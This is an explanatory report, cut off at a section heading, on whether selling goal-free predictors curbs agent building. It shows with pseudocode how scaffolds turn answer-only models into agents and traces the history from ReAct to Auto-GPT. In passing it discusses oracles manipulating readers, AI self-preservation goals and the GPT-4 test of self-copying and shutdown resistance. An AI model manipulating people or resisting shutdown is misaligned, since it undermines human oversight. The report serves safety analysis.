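# Building agents on answer-only AI: whether selling predictors without goals reduces demand for autonomy

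## Answer-only AI, agents and the question in dispute

Many companies sell access to AI models that only answer customers' questions, returning text or a probability. Some proposals for safer advanced AI would have suppliers offer only such models, because a system with no goals and no power to act seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. However, a customer can write a program that acts on the answers.

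Suppose a wholesaler of bicycle parts buys such access and wants to chase late deliveries. An employee writes a few dozen lines of code that send the model a description of the task, a list of four commands (look up an order, search the mailbox, send an email, stop) and a question about which command a competent clerk would give next. The model returns a line of text that names an order to look up. The code looks up the order, adds the result to the description, and sends everything again with the same question. After several rounds, a factory has received an email about a missing crate of brake cables, and the model answers "stop". The wholesaler's code sent that email, because the model has no means of sending one.

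The wholesaler bought answer-only access, a paid interface that takes a question, returns text or a probability, and does nothing else. It now runs an agent, which is a system that chooses actions toward a goal, observes the results and chooses again. The code that turns one into the other is the scaffold. It contains the loop that repeats the question, the tools (the order lookup and the mail program), a memory of earlier steps, in some cases a planner that divides the task into parts, and a rule for stopping. Wrapping means putting a scaffold around a model that its supplier sold only to answer questions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the same cycle of planning, acting and observing, and do not count a system without it as an AI agent. They use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools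 and memory added to it. Many other writers use "harness" for the whole.

Autonomy is how much an agent does between one human decision and the next. In the wholesaler's case, it depends on the wholesaler's code. One line can make the program wait for an employee's approval before each email, and deleting that line raises the agent's autonomy without changing the model.

A predictor is a model trained to predict what is true or likely, not to bring anything about. The term describes how a developer trained the model, while "answer-only access" describes what the supplier sells, and a product can have one without the other. A company could train a model on multi-step tasks with tools and then sell it through an interface that only returns text. A customer who built an agent on that model would also get the behavior it learned from that training. The proposals at issue call for both a predictor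 and an answer-only interface.

The model behind such a service keeps nothing from one call to the next, so in the tenth round of the errand it has no record of the first nine unless the code sends that record back. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, models this mathematically. A program sends a query *q* to a "stationary oracle", which draws a response from a probability distribution that depends only on *q*. The query therefore has to include any earlier progress, and the calling program builds it from its own transcript of previous questions and answers. Suppliers commonly charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, so the firm pays to send the same material repeatedly. If the first query is 1,000 tokens long and every round adds 500, the tenth query is 5,500 tokens long, and the firm has paid to send 32,500 in all. A system that keeps its own state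 between steps can avoid some of that repetition, and Wang shows that it can do the same task at the same quality for less. Firms can still wrap a stateless model, but statelessness makes the result more expensive to run.

### Tools and oracles

The idea of supplying powerful AI as an adviser predates the models now used that way. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool and distinguished it from an agent by its instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available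 data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed the calculation to be separated from the action, and that a general AI built as a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

His argument depends on the second instruction being easy to swap. This favoured safety as long as the programmer who built the system decided which version to write. Once a company sells the tool to others, the buyer can supply the missing instruction, and the wholesaler's scaffold does little more than that. One reader at the time replied that "Tools can be used to build agents" in the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the essay.

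Related work uses the term "oracle", which LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they found that controlling even such a limited system presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different because the oracles he had read about had goals of their own and makers who hoped to confine them, whereas a tool would have no goals.

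The distinction matters because much of the oracle work guards against an AI that manipulates its readers through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two remedies. One, the counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only in the rare cases when an automatic system hides its answer from everyone and later checks it against events. Nobody reads the rewarded answers, so the oracle gains no reward by manipulating readers. They tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed the result. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. As the design implies, the network learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, so its error fell to zero when forecasts were hidden but stayed above zero when they were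 public.

The other remedy, the low-bandwidth oracle, may only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. A short list also makes it easy to build a scaffold around the oracle. The wholesaler's model chose among four commands that each looked harmless, and repeating the choice produced an agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that a series of individually safe outputs can become dangerous in combination if the oracle's reward extends over several questions, so they required each question to be rewarded separately. This requirement governs the oracle's incentives but does not stop a customer from combining the answers for his own purposes.

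### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, a non-agentic design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues put forward in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). They argue that the leading companies are heading toward general-purpose agents that nobody knows how to control, and they offer Scientist AI as an alternative. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing the design.

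Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions by estimating the probability that a statement is true, or that an event will happen, under stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues want a training objective whose single best solution is the correct probabilities, so that more computing power brings the answers closer to them. Several precautions are meant to keep goals from emerging. The training objective does not depend on interaction with the real world, and the system can make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, an idea close to the counterfactual oracle.

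The researchers foresee three main uses for Scientist AI. First, it could help human scientists, in medicine for example, by proposing explanations and helping to design experiments. Second, it could serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's action might cause and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold. Third, it could help people build still more capable AI safely, a job the researchers consider especially dangerous to hand to agents. The guardrail is meant for a world in which someone has built agents anyway, so it would be useful even if selling Scientist AI did nothing to reduce their number. In 2026 Bengio set out a plan for an agentic version of Scientist AI itself.

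In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor could turn the system into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continually feeding back the observations that follow each action. They propose to prevent this with a combination of technical guardrails, security around the system's use, and law. They treat such wrapping as misuse, and their example is a dangerous new weapon, though they also mention economic motives. The wholesaler's program uses the same method for brake cables. If ordinary customers wrap the system for ordinary reasons, measures designed to catch a few malicious users will also pick up many harmless ones, and a supplier would have to decide whether to stop them too.

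They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. When a customer builds an agent around a predictor, the supplier provides the intelligence, and the customer's scaffold provides the affordances and states the goal. It is much less clear whether a goal written into a query makes the combined system goal-directed in the sense that worries safety researchers.

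### The claim and its parts

This report tests the claim that if suppliers sell only predictors, customers will have fewer or weaker agents. Bengio and colleagues come close to this claim when they hope that safe ways of obtaining many of AI's benefits would make it easier to agree on global rules against the gravest risks. In this modest version, predictors make restraint easier, and the rules then limit agents. In a stronger version, the change in supply would be enough by itself, because customers would be content with advice once good advice was on sale. Both versions conflate three questions that have different answers and need different evidence: whether customers still want autonomy, whether they can build it from what they have bought, and whether what they build is as capable and as risky as an agent that a developer trained to act.

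In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described how he automates his work. He writes a program to answer a question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. In his experience a good answering program is a step towards an agent, which would mean that better predictors increase demand for autonomy. But this is one man's account of routine computer maintenance, where errors are mostly recoverable, and a hospital or a bank might well use such a program only for advice. Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He thought that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right response was to stop them through security. That conventional wisdom has at least loosened, since Reid and colleagues report that organisations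 already use agents to process documents, serve customers and write production code. These deployments do not refute Karnofsky, who was writing about machines with general intelligence at or above human level.

Whether customers *can* build agents is a more technical question. Developers have been wrapping models to make agents since 2020, with Auto-GPT (2023) a famous example, so the doubt is whether they can still do it when a supplier tries to prevent it or the predictor is of an unfamiliar kind. For example, if a service returns only a probability, the scaffold has to propose the candidate actions itself. Demand for wrapping may also be low even if it is easy. If wrapping is hard but demand is high, customers who cannot get autonomy from one supplier may buy an agent from another, in which case the total number of agents hardly changes.

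A customer may build an agent and find that it performs poorly. Reid and colleagues call a harness and scaffold "necessary but not sufficient" for competence. They attribute much of the ability of current agents to targeted work by the companies that train the models, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. A pure predictor would not have had that training. If the training makes a large difference, selling only predictors would leave the world with weaker agents, even if everyone wanted strong ones and knew how to write the loop. The difference may be small, though, if a very good predictor can work out what a skilled agent would do next.

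Risk needs separate treatment from capability, because a wrapped predictor could be as effective as an agent-trained model and still be safer, or clumsier and more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues see the worst danger in goals that arise from training, above all self-preservation, which an AI may acquire because surviving helps with almost any other aim. One can argue that a predictor that really had no such goals would not acquire them from a few dozen lines of a customer's code, and LawZero's 2026 safety paper discusses this argument. The plans an AI proposes can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, imagined a planning system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, when no human can verify that the protein will fold as described. Someone who approves the plan is taking it on trust, so it matters less than it first appears whether a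 person or a program carries it out.

Errors can also be harder to undo when answers become actions. Wang observes that a wrong response from an answer-only system usually requires no more than another query, whereas a wrong action can put the goal permanently out of reach. An employee who gets a bad answer from the wholesaler's model can ask again, but a scaffold that gets the same answer emails the factory, which no property of the predictor can undo.

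## How a loop turns answers into actions

The wholesaler's scaffold fits in eleven lines of pseudocode:

```
goal = "Get a firm delivery date for the late crate of brake cables"
history = empty list
repeat at most 25 times:
    question = goal + list of commands + history + "Which command comes next?"
    answer = ask_model(question)
    command = the part of answer between two agreed markers
    if command is "stop": leave the loop
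    if command is not on the list: result = "invalid command"
    otherwise: result = run(command)
    add command and result to history
show history to an employee
```

Only the fifth line involves the supplier. The agent acts on the ninth line, where the function `run` reads the first word of the command and calls the order database or the mail program. Rewriting `run` to display each email instead of sending it would turn the agent back into a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

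The loop depends on the tenth line, which adds the result to the history. The model is stateless, so without that line the program would probably keep looking up the same order. Adding the result changes the next question, and in this sense the system observes what it has done.

Models tend to surround a command with explanation, so the prompt has to specify a fixed format. The prompt in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) includes a task, the number of steps taken, the most recent observations and actions, and the available actions. It instructs the model to reason step by step and then write one action between a pair of tags, so that the code can find the action and skip the reasoning. The prompt in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) lists two commands for a simulated shop, one to search and one to click, and states that an invalid action does nothing. A customer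 can send prompts like these through the same interface as any other question.

The loop ends when the model answers "stop" or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Without that limit, a model that never answered "stop" would keep adding to the customer's bill. Researchers set the limit to suit the task. *R³L* (2026) allows 25 steps in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and 15 in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

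### What tools, memory, planners and critics add

Each new tool requires a line in the list of commands and a branch in `run`. Most tools add one ability, but a tool that executes programs adds everything a program can do on that computer. Reid and colleagues distinguish the parts of a scaffold that widen the range of actions from those, such as memory and planning, that improve the model's performance without changing the model.

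The simplest memory is the full history. When that grows too long, the scaffold can send only the last few steps, as *From Outcomes to Steps* does in its prompt, or give the model commands for writing notes to a file and reading them back. To add a planner, the code asks the model to divide the goal into parts before the loop starts, then runs the loop once for each part. Auto-GPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, elaborated on this design.

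A self-critic adds a question just before `run`. The question can take the form of a prompt in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), which describes the situation, lists two candidate actions and asks for the better next step and the reason for choosing it. A scaffold can then run the action the model picks. This catches some slips, but a model that criticises its own proposals will tend to miss mistakes caused by gaps in its knowledge.

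Planning and criticism require nothing from the supplier except more answers. A customer with answer-only access can add both.

### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard published form. In the paper's notation, the agent at time *t* has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the observations and actions so far. It chooses its next action by a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives each action a probability in that context. The paper's innovation was to add *L*, the set of all pieces of text, to *A*, the set of actions that affect the environment. An action from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing outside the program and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, where it can influence later choices.

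The researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without further training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each a person's record of the thoughts, actions and observations that solved one task. In ALFWorld, the thoughts divided the goal into parts, recorded which were done, and included common-sense guesses about where to look for things (a desk lamp is probably on a desk).

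Both test environments require many steps. An ALFWorld house can have more than 50 locations, and an expert may need more than 50 actions to finish a chore such as examining a sheet of paper under a lamp. In WebShop, the agent has to search 1.18 million products and buy one that fits a description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. Yao and colleagues tested agents on 134 unseen ALFWorld games and 500 WebShop instructions.

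| | ALFWorld: games completed | WebShop: purchases meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with thoughts (ReAct) | 71% with the best of six prompts, 57% on average | 40.0% |
| Loop without thoughts | 45% with the best of six prompts | 30.1% |
| Agents trained for the task | 37% | 29.1% by imitation, 28.7% with reinforcement learning added |
| Human experts | – | 59.6% |

The ALFWorld agent in the third row had learned from 100,000 expert records for each type of task, whereas PaLM saw two examples. The thoughts made a large difference. In one game without thoughts, PaLM did not account for the fact that the pepper shaker it needed wasn't in the sink, and kept issuing impossible commands. When the researchers restricted the thoughts to what the agent could see and what remained to be done, the best ALFWorld result fell from 71% to 53%.

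The comparison with trained agents is somewhat generous to ReAct. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that an earlier team trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks and did far better than the trained agent in the table. They left out that result because the team had trained one model on all the task types together. The WebShop figure also varies with the set-up. When *DICE* (2025) ran ReAct as a baseline, ReAct completed 57.5% of ALFWorld games, close to the original average, but only 28.0% of WebShop purchases.

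These results are old, and the industry no longer uses the model that produced them, PaLM. They matter here because PaLM had learned to predict text and had no training in household chores or shopping, yet a loop and one or two examples were enough to make it a usable, if unreliable, agent. Yao and colleagues also saw that the danger lay in what they connected the model to, so they restricted it to Wikipedia and WebShop, where it could not edit articles or make real purchases.

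### A predictor that returns only probabilities

PaLM could write its next command, but the Predictor at the centre of Scientist AI does not write commands. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define it as a stateless function that takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. The sixth line of the pseudocode has nothing to read. The scaffold has to bring its own list of possible actions and ask about each of them, using this rule:

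> Among the candidate actions *a*, take the one with the highest *Q*(goal reached | action *a* is taken, situation).

Suppose the crate is still missing and the scaffold has three candidate steps. For each, it queries the predictor for the probability that the wholesaler will have a firm delivery date by Friday if the scaffold takes that step now. Emailing the factory again scores 0.40, searching the mailbox for a shipping notice 0.55, and emailing the haulage company with the order number 0.72. The scaffold emails the haulage company, adds the reply to its description of the situation, and scores a new set of candidates.

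None of these queries is a request for a recommendation. A manager could have sent the same three and weighed the answers before deciding. Here, a line of the customer's code makes the choice by finding the largest of three numbers.

The 0.72 depends on more than the next step, because the scaffold's later actions may also affect the date. The customer can specify what happens next by adding an assumption to the query, for example that an ordinary clerk will take over after this step. If the probabilities are correct and the clerk's own choice is always among the candidates, a scaffold that always takes the highest-scoring action will do at least as well as that clerk. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning.

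The scoring loop needs many more calls than the text loop: 300 instead of 25 when there are 12 candidates at each of 25 steps. If the first query is 1,000 tokens long and every round adds 500, as in the wholesaler's earlier errand, the text loop sends 175,000 tokens over 25 rounds and the scoring loop sends 2.1 million. The scaffold can send each round's 12 queries simultaneously, so the delay grows less than the bill. Scoring complete plans would be infeasible, since 12 options at each of 25 steps make about 10²⁷ sequences.

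#### Where the candidates come from

ALFWorld lists the permitted actions at every step, but office work has no such list. "Send an email" covers every email anyone could write, and a predictor that only scores statements will not draft one. Something else has to propose the candidates. An ordinary text generator can do this, such as a cheap commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

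The generator doesn't have to be very good. If one in five of its proposals is a sound next step, and the proposals are independent, a set of 12 will include at least one sound step 93% of the time. In practice a generator's proposals resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, and the predictor cannot choose a step the generator didn't propose. Still, a mediocre generator paired with an excellent predictor can make a better agent than the generator alone. Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow for a similar arrangement, in which a scaffold queries both an untrusted agentic model and a guardrail, and note that the whole system may then be agentic even though the Predictor is not.

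In principle, a customer could do without the second model. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor keeps enough information to recover ordinary text prediction. Given the beginning of a text, a customer could ask how likely it is to continue with a particular token, and the answers for all tokens would give the distribution that a language model uses to choose the next one. Asking about every token would be slow, but the customer could instead ask how likely the next token is to be in the first half of a numbered list, pick a half at random according to that probability, and keep halving until one token remains. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, this takes 16 questions per token, or 1,600 for an email of 100 tokens. The researchers present the recovery of text prediction as an engineering requirement that they have not tested. If it holds, customers could still generate text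 through an interface that returns only numbers, but they would have to ask many questions to do so.

#### The chess classifier

Critics of Scientist AI have made the same point with an example from chess. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrasted a chess program, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that learns from observations. One critic replied that it would be easy to train a classifier that sorts chess moves by quality. Anyone who plays the move it rates highest has a chess-playing agent, even though the model is the same and people have only started calling its outputs "moves". The critic added that even a language model can be described as merely predicting the next token, so a description that leaves out agency tells us little about whether the system is an agent.

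The objection is right about what customers can build, and the rule for choosing actions generalizes it. But converting answers into actions is usually harder than it is in chess, where the rules supply a complete list of legal moves and the board shows nearly everything that matters. The wholesaler has neither, so it needs a text generator to list possible actions and a memory to keep track of the situation, and both can fail.

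People disagree more about whether the converted classifier is as worrying as a trained agent. A defender of the proposal argued that powerful agents are dangerous because training selects their outputs for causing certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle instead answers according to a standard of truth, whatever the reader plans to do with the answers. But the defender accepted that a scaffold connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could, in principle, produce dangerous agency.

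Bengio now describes the conversion himself. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. The safety goal adds a guardrail to the rule. With such questions, he said, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled that critics had once objected to the plan because this conversion was so easy. Bengio replied that he intends to do something like it while preserving the predictor's safety properties. He and his critics therefore agree that the rule yields an agent. Nobody knows yet how good an agent it would yield with Scientist AI, because a rough first version was only planned at the time of the interview.

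### Where the loop breaks

Small failure rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 30 steps is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. To finish half of such tasks, an agent must succeed at each step about 97.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, which is too pessimistic for tasks where mistakes are easy to detect. If the scaffold detects and repairs half of them, the effective success rate per step rises to 0.975 and the chance of finishing to about 47%. Reid and colleagues say agents are strong in software engineering partly because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In long-range planning, nothing checks whether a plan was the best one, and an early error affects every later step.

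ReAct had trouble recovering from repeated steps and failed searches. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of its failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that includes runs in which the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions without escaping the loop. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to reformulate its approach. They suspected that the model repeated itself because it always chose the most probable next token, and that a different way of choosing tokens might reduce the repetition.

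A probability-only predictor adds another source of error, because choosing the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high. Suppose that 12 candidates each have a true chance of 0.50, and that the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will average about 0.66. The scaffold will pick more or less at random but appear to have found a good option, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Bengio wants the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, which would also help a customer's scaffold discount the doubtful ones.

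The context can also fill up, because every model has a limit on the length of its input. Yao and colleagues found that complex tasks with many possible actions can need more worked examples than fit. Today's limits are far higher, but Reid and colleagues still list losing track of the task over longer contexts among the weaknesses of language models. Sending only the last few steps keeps the prompt short but drops earlier information. If the wholesaler's scaffold keeps five steps, an order number found at step 2 is gone by step 8 unless something has copied it into a note. A summary also saves space, but a mistake in it becomes part of the situation described in every later question.

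The ninth line of the pseudocode runs whatever command it receives. The check before it catches commands that are not on the list, but not an email to the wrong factory, which is a valid command. In Wang's model, actions that put a goal out of reach can cap the quality an agent achieves on a task, so that asking more questions no longer helps. For example, if every route to the goal includes ten irreversible steps, each with a 2% chance of making the goal unreachable, the success rate cannot exceed about 82%, however careful the agent is between those steps.

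#### What follows from an action and what accompanies it

The rule for choosing actions is also ambiguous. "Action *a* is taken" could mean that somebody happened to take it, as people did in the predictor's training records, or that the scaffold steps in and takes it now. The two readings can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the wholesaler has records of 1,000 orders, and its clerks mostly chase the ones that look late.

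| | Chased: arrived on time | Left alone: arrived on time |
|---|---|---|
| Orders going well | 38 of 40 | 722 of 760 |
| Orders in trouble | 80 of 160 | 10 of 40 |
| All orders | 118 of 200 (59%) | 732 of 800 (92%) |

A predictor that answers from the bottom row will give an order a 0.59 chance of arriving on time if the firm chases it and 0.92 if the firm leaves it alone, so the scaffold will never chase anything. The bottom row is misleading because chased orders are more likely to be in trouble already. Chasing doubles the chance that an order in trouble arrives on time, from 25% to 50%, and makes no difference to the others. If the firm chased every order, 86% would arrive on time, compared with 81% if it chased none.

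Stating in the query that the order is in trouble would solve the problem here. But clerks often act on information that no record contains, such as a worried voice on the telephone, and the scaffold cannot include information it lacks. A related error can arise from the loop's own past actions. If the loop has emailed the wrong haulage company, the history shows a supposedly competent clerk emailing that company, and the model may infer that the clerk had a good reason.

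Statisticians write do(*a*) for an action that someone imposes from outside, to distinguish it from one that merely occurred. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require their Predictor to learn to answer queries of this type about the release of its own predictions, since publishing a forecast has consequences of its own. Adding such an intervention to a query may change the Predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. So for the wholesaler's orders, do(chase) would no longer count as evidence that the order was already in trouble. The researchers suggest teaching this with examples drawn from causal models and leave a fully rigorous treatment for later work.

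A guardrail needs the same ability because it has to estimate the harm an action would cause, which may differ from the harm that usually accompanies that action. A developer who trains a predictor to do this well also trains it to answer the question about goals that a customer's scaffold sends it.

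## How developers turned chat models into agents, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an interface to its language model GPT-3, on 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) called the interface "text in, text out". A customer sent some text, and GPT-3 returned a continuation meant to match its pattern. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so OpenAI was selling something close to what the goal-free proposals describe, a predictor behind an answer-only interface. However, GPT-3 predicted what people would write rather than what was true.

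OpenAI gave access only to approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, and OpenAI listed keeping a human in the loop as one design that could make it safer. Customers with access could still experiment before this review.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that one of OpenAI's own demonstrations turned plain English into Unix commands after a handful of examples. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who tested the API that month, singled out the same demonstration, a "Natural Language Shell", among those on the API's homepage. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, such as those for listing files or deleting a folder. GPT-3 could only write the command, but a customer needed just one more line of code to run it. A forum writer later recalled that somebody did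 this within weeks, in June 2020, and tried to make the result autonomous. The forum writer didn't name the person or say how well the experiment worked.

### Browsers and command lines, 2021 and 2022

A better-documented attempt came a year later, when the developer Sharif Shameem (2021) announced on 17 June 2021 that he had given GPT-3 access to the Chrome browser with the objective "please buy me Airpods". He used the ordinary interface and put a few examples in the prompt, but did not train the model further. The program found the product page on Walmart's website and then got sidetracked by the privacy policy.

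Shameem's main difficulty was that even a simplified list of a web page's contents was far too long for one prompt. His code cut the list into pieces and asked GPT-3 to propose an action for each. It then used another prompt to compare the proposals and pick the best, as in a tournament. Shameem pointed out that the time needed to choose an action grows only with the logarithm of the page's length. For example, if the code cuts a page into 16 pieces and compares proposals in pairs, it needs one round of proposals and four of comparisons. A page twice as long needs only one more round, but the bill roughly doubles because the number of calls rises from 31 to 63.

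Suppliers were also working on models that could act. In August 2021 OpenAI announced Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 also trained on billions of lines of public code, and advertised that it could interpret simple commands and execute them on the user's behalf. In practice the model wrote code and a surrounding program ran it. That December, OpenAI published WebGPT, a research version of GPT-3 trained to search the web through a text-only browser, first on records of people doing the same searches and then on people's judgements of the answers. WebGPT was trained as an agent, though a narrow one, and OpenAI did not sell it.

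Outside developers kept using the untrained kind. In 2022 the researcher Sergey Karayev connected GPT-3 to a Python interpreter, according to The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python*. He prompted the model to answer each question with a short Python program, and a computer in the cloud ran the program and displayed the result. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic, but this setup let it calculate exactly and send requests to other services.

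In September 2022 Adept, a start-up whose founders included former Google and OpenAI researchers, demonstrated ACT-1, a model trained on recordings of people using software. Two weeks later Nat Friedman (2022), a former chief executive of GitHub, showed natbot, a program that used GPT-3 to control a browser. He said Shameem's experiment and Adept's work had inspired it. According to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 account of early agents, natbot could make a restaurant reservation from a single instruction.

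Friedman described natbot as "quite flakey". He had barely worked on the prompt. He found it hardest to extract a page from Chrome and shorten it enough to fit in a single GPT-3 prompt, and he hired a freelancer to do this. One user reported that Walmart blocked natbot as a bot after about five seconds. The project's page, *Drive a browser with GPT-3*, lists improvements he wanted, including a better prompt, a better way to turn pages into text and the ability to switch between tabs. A customer could make all of these changes to the scaffold without OpenAI's help.

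#### The loop as a library

In October 2022, the month of the ReAct paper, the programmer Harrison Chase released LangChain, a free code library for linking prompts to one another and to tools. Developers no longer had to write the ReAct loop themselves. Williams's *GPT Automator*, the published code of a hackathon project that controlled a Mac by voice, shows how little work remained. His team wrote a few functions, such as one that opened a web address, and gave each a short description. They passed the functions to LangChain with a setting called "zero-shot-react-description", and LangChain put the descriptions into GPT-3's prompt and ran a ReAct loop. Six months after LangChain's release, Latent Space put the value of the company behind it at $200 million, so scaffolds for other companies' models were already commercially valuable.

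Some wrapping projects of this time were not yet agents. In December 2022, *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (Mandis, 2022) presented a tool for asking a computer about itself. GPT-3 wrote a command that seemed likely to produce the relevant information, the tool ran it, and GPT-3 answered the question from the output. Mandis called running the command "completely reckless" and advised people not to use the tool. The process ended after one command, so GPT-3 could not try another if the first failed. *Giving ChatGPT access to a real terminal..?* describes a similar program that sent any error messages back to ChatGPT, which could then propose new commands. The user could accept, skip or deny each command.

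### The loop test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test what the model could do when wrapped in a program. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, the evaluators put GPT-4 in a simple loop that could run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of the model. They wanted to know whether such a program, with a cloud computer and a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

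GPT-4 was ineffective at this. The evaluators had tested early versions that were not trained for the task, and OpenAI cautioned that the final version differed in relevant ways. The method matters more to the history of wrapping than the result, because OpenAI and its evaluators assumed that what a text model could do in the world depended partly on the code around it. They built some of that code because customers might do the same.

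OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text and then trained it on people's ratings of its answers, so it was not a pure predictor. But it was still made for answering, because the second stage of training aimed mostly at helpful and harmless replies, not at long tasks with tools.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4's release. Its original demonstration was an AI meant to develop and run businesses solely to increase the user's net worth. On 2 April, Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle who did not consider himself a software developer, published the code of BabyAGI. Neither man had trained a model. Latent Space explained that both programs ran existing models in a potentially endless loop to pursue a broad goal that the user typed in.

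Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces BabyAGI to HustleGPT, a trend in which people asked ChatGPT to act as a start-up's co-founder. ChatGPT supplied the business ideas, plans and marketing copy, and the person did the rest. Nakajima, BabyAGI's creator, wondered whether he could automate the whole process. He soon decided the program was better suited to carrying out tasks than to founding companies.

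#### How the two programs worked

*What is BabyAGI?*, by Belcic and Stryker, describes BabyAGI as a program that keeps a list of tasks and repeats three steps. It sends the model the first task, along with the overall objective and relevant results from earlier tasks, and stores the answer. It then asks the model which new tasks follow from that answer. Finally, it asks the model to put the remaining tasks in order. The program stops when the list is empty or another stopping condition is met.

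The task list may never become empty. If each round finishes one task and adds two, a list that starts with one task has 11 after ten rounds. Each round also takes three calls to the model, only one of which does work the user wanted.

Nakajima's original version did not carry out the model's answers. If the bicycle wholesaler had used it to chase a late crate and one task had been "email the factory", the model would have written an email and the program would have saved that text as the task's result. The program could then have written later questions as if the email had been sent. Other developers, including a team at LangChain, quickly made versions that acted on the internet. E2B, a start-up that keeps a list of agents, describes an offshoot that executes shell commands. It installed a set of programming tools on Linux and built an app with them. The description recommends running it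 in a virtual machine because it might break the computer it runs on.

Nakajima's system had a planner and a memory but no function to run its answers. Kahn says it became popular partly because the code was so simple. Once the code was public, others easily added the missing function within about two weeks, so the answer-only design did not stop people from turning the system into an agent.

Auto-GPT could act from the start. It could copy code from GitHub, post tweets, generate images and start further agents. Its code was also much longer:

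| | BabyAGI | Auto-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2 April 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
| Lines of code | under 150 at first, about 800 two weeks later | about 7,300 two weeks after release |
| Settings for the user to fill in | 10 | 50 |
| Carried out its answers at first | no | yes |

By default, users had to type "yes" to approve each step Auto-GPT took. They could switch to a continuous mode, either for a set number of steps or without limit. Latent Space warned that this mode was very likely to go wrong and needed close monitoring.

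Both programs could use a vector database for memory, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that a program can find passages with a similar meaning. Latent Space asked why people were using one to store about ten items, which a plain list could have held. Kahn wrote that these programs linked their prompts with LangChain, a specialist library, but Latent Space found that neither did. Nakajima had added it to BabyAGI and then removed it. Developers could evidently build an agent without such a library.

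#### Spread, uses and cost

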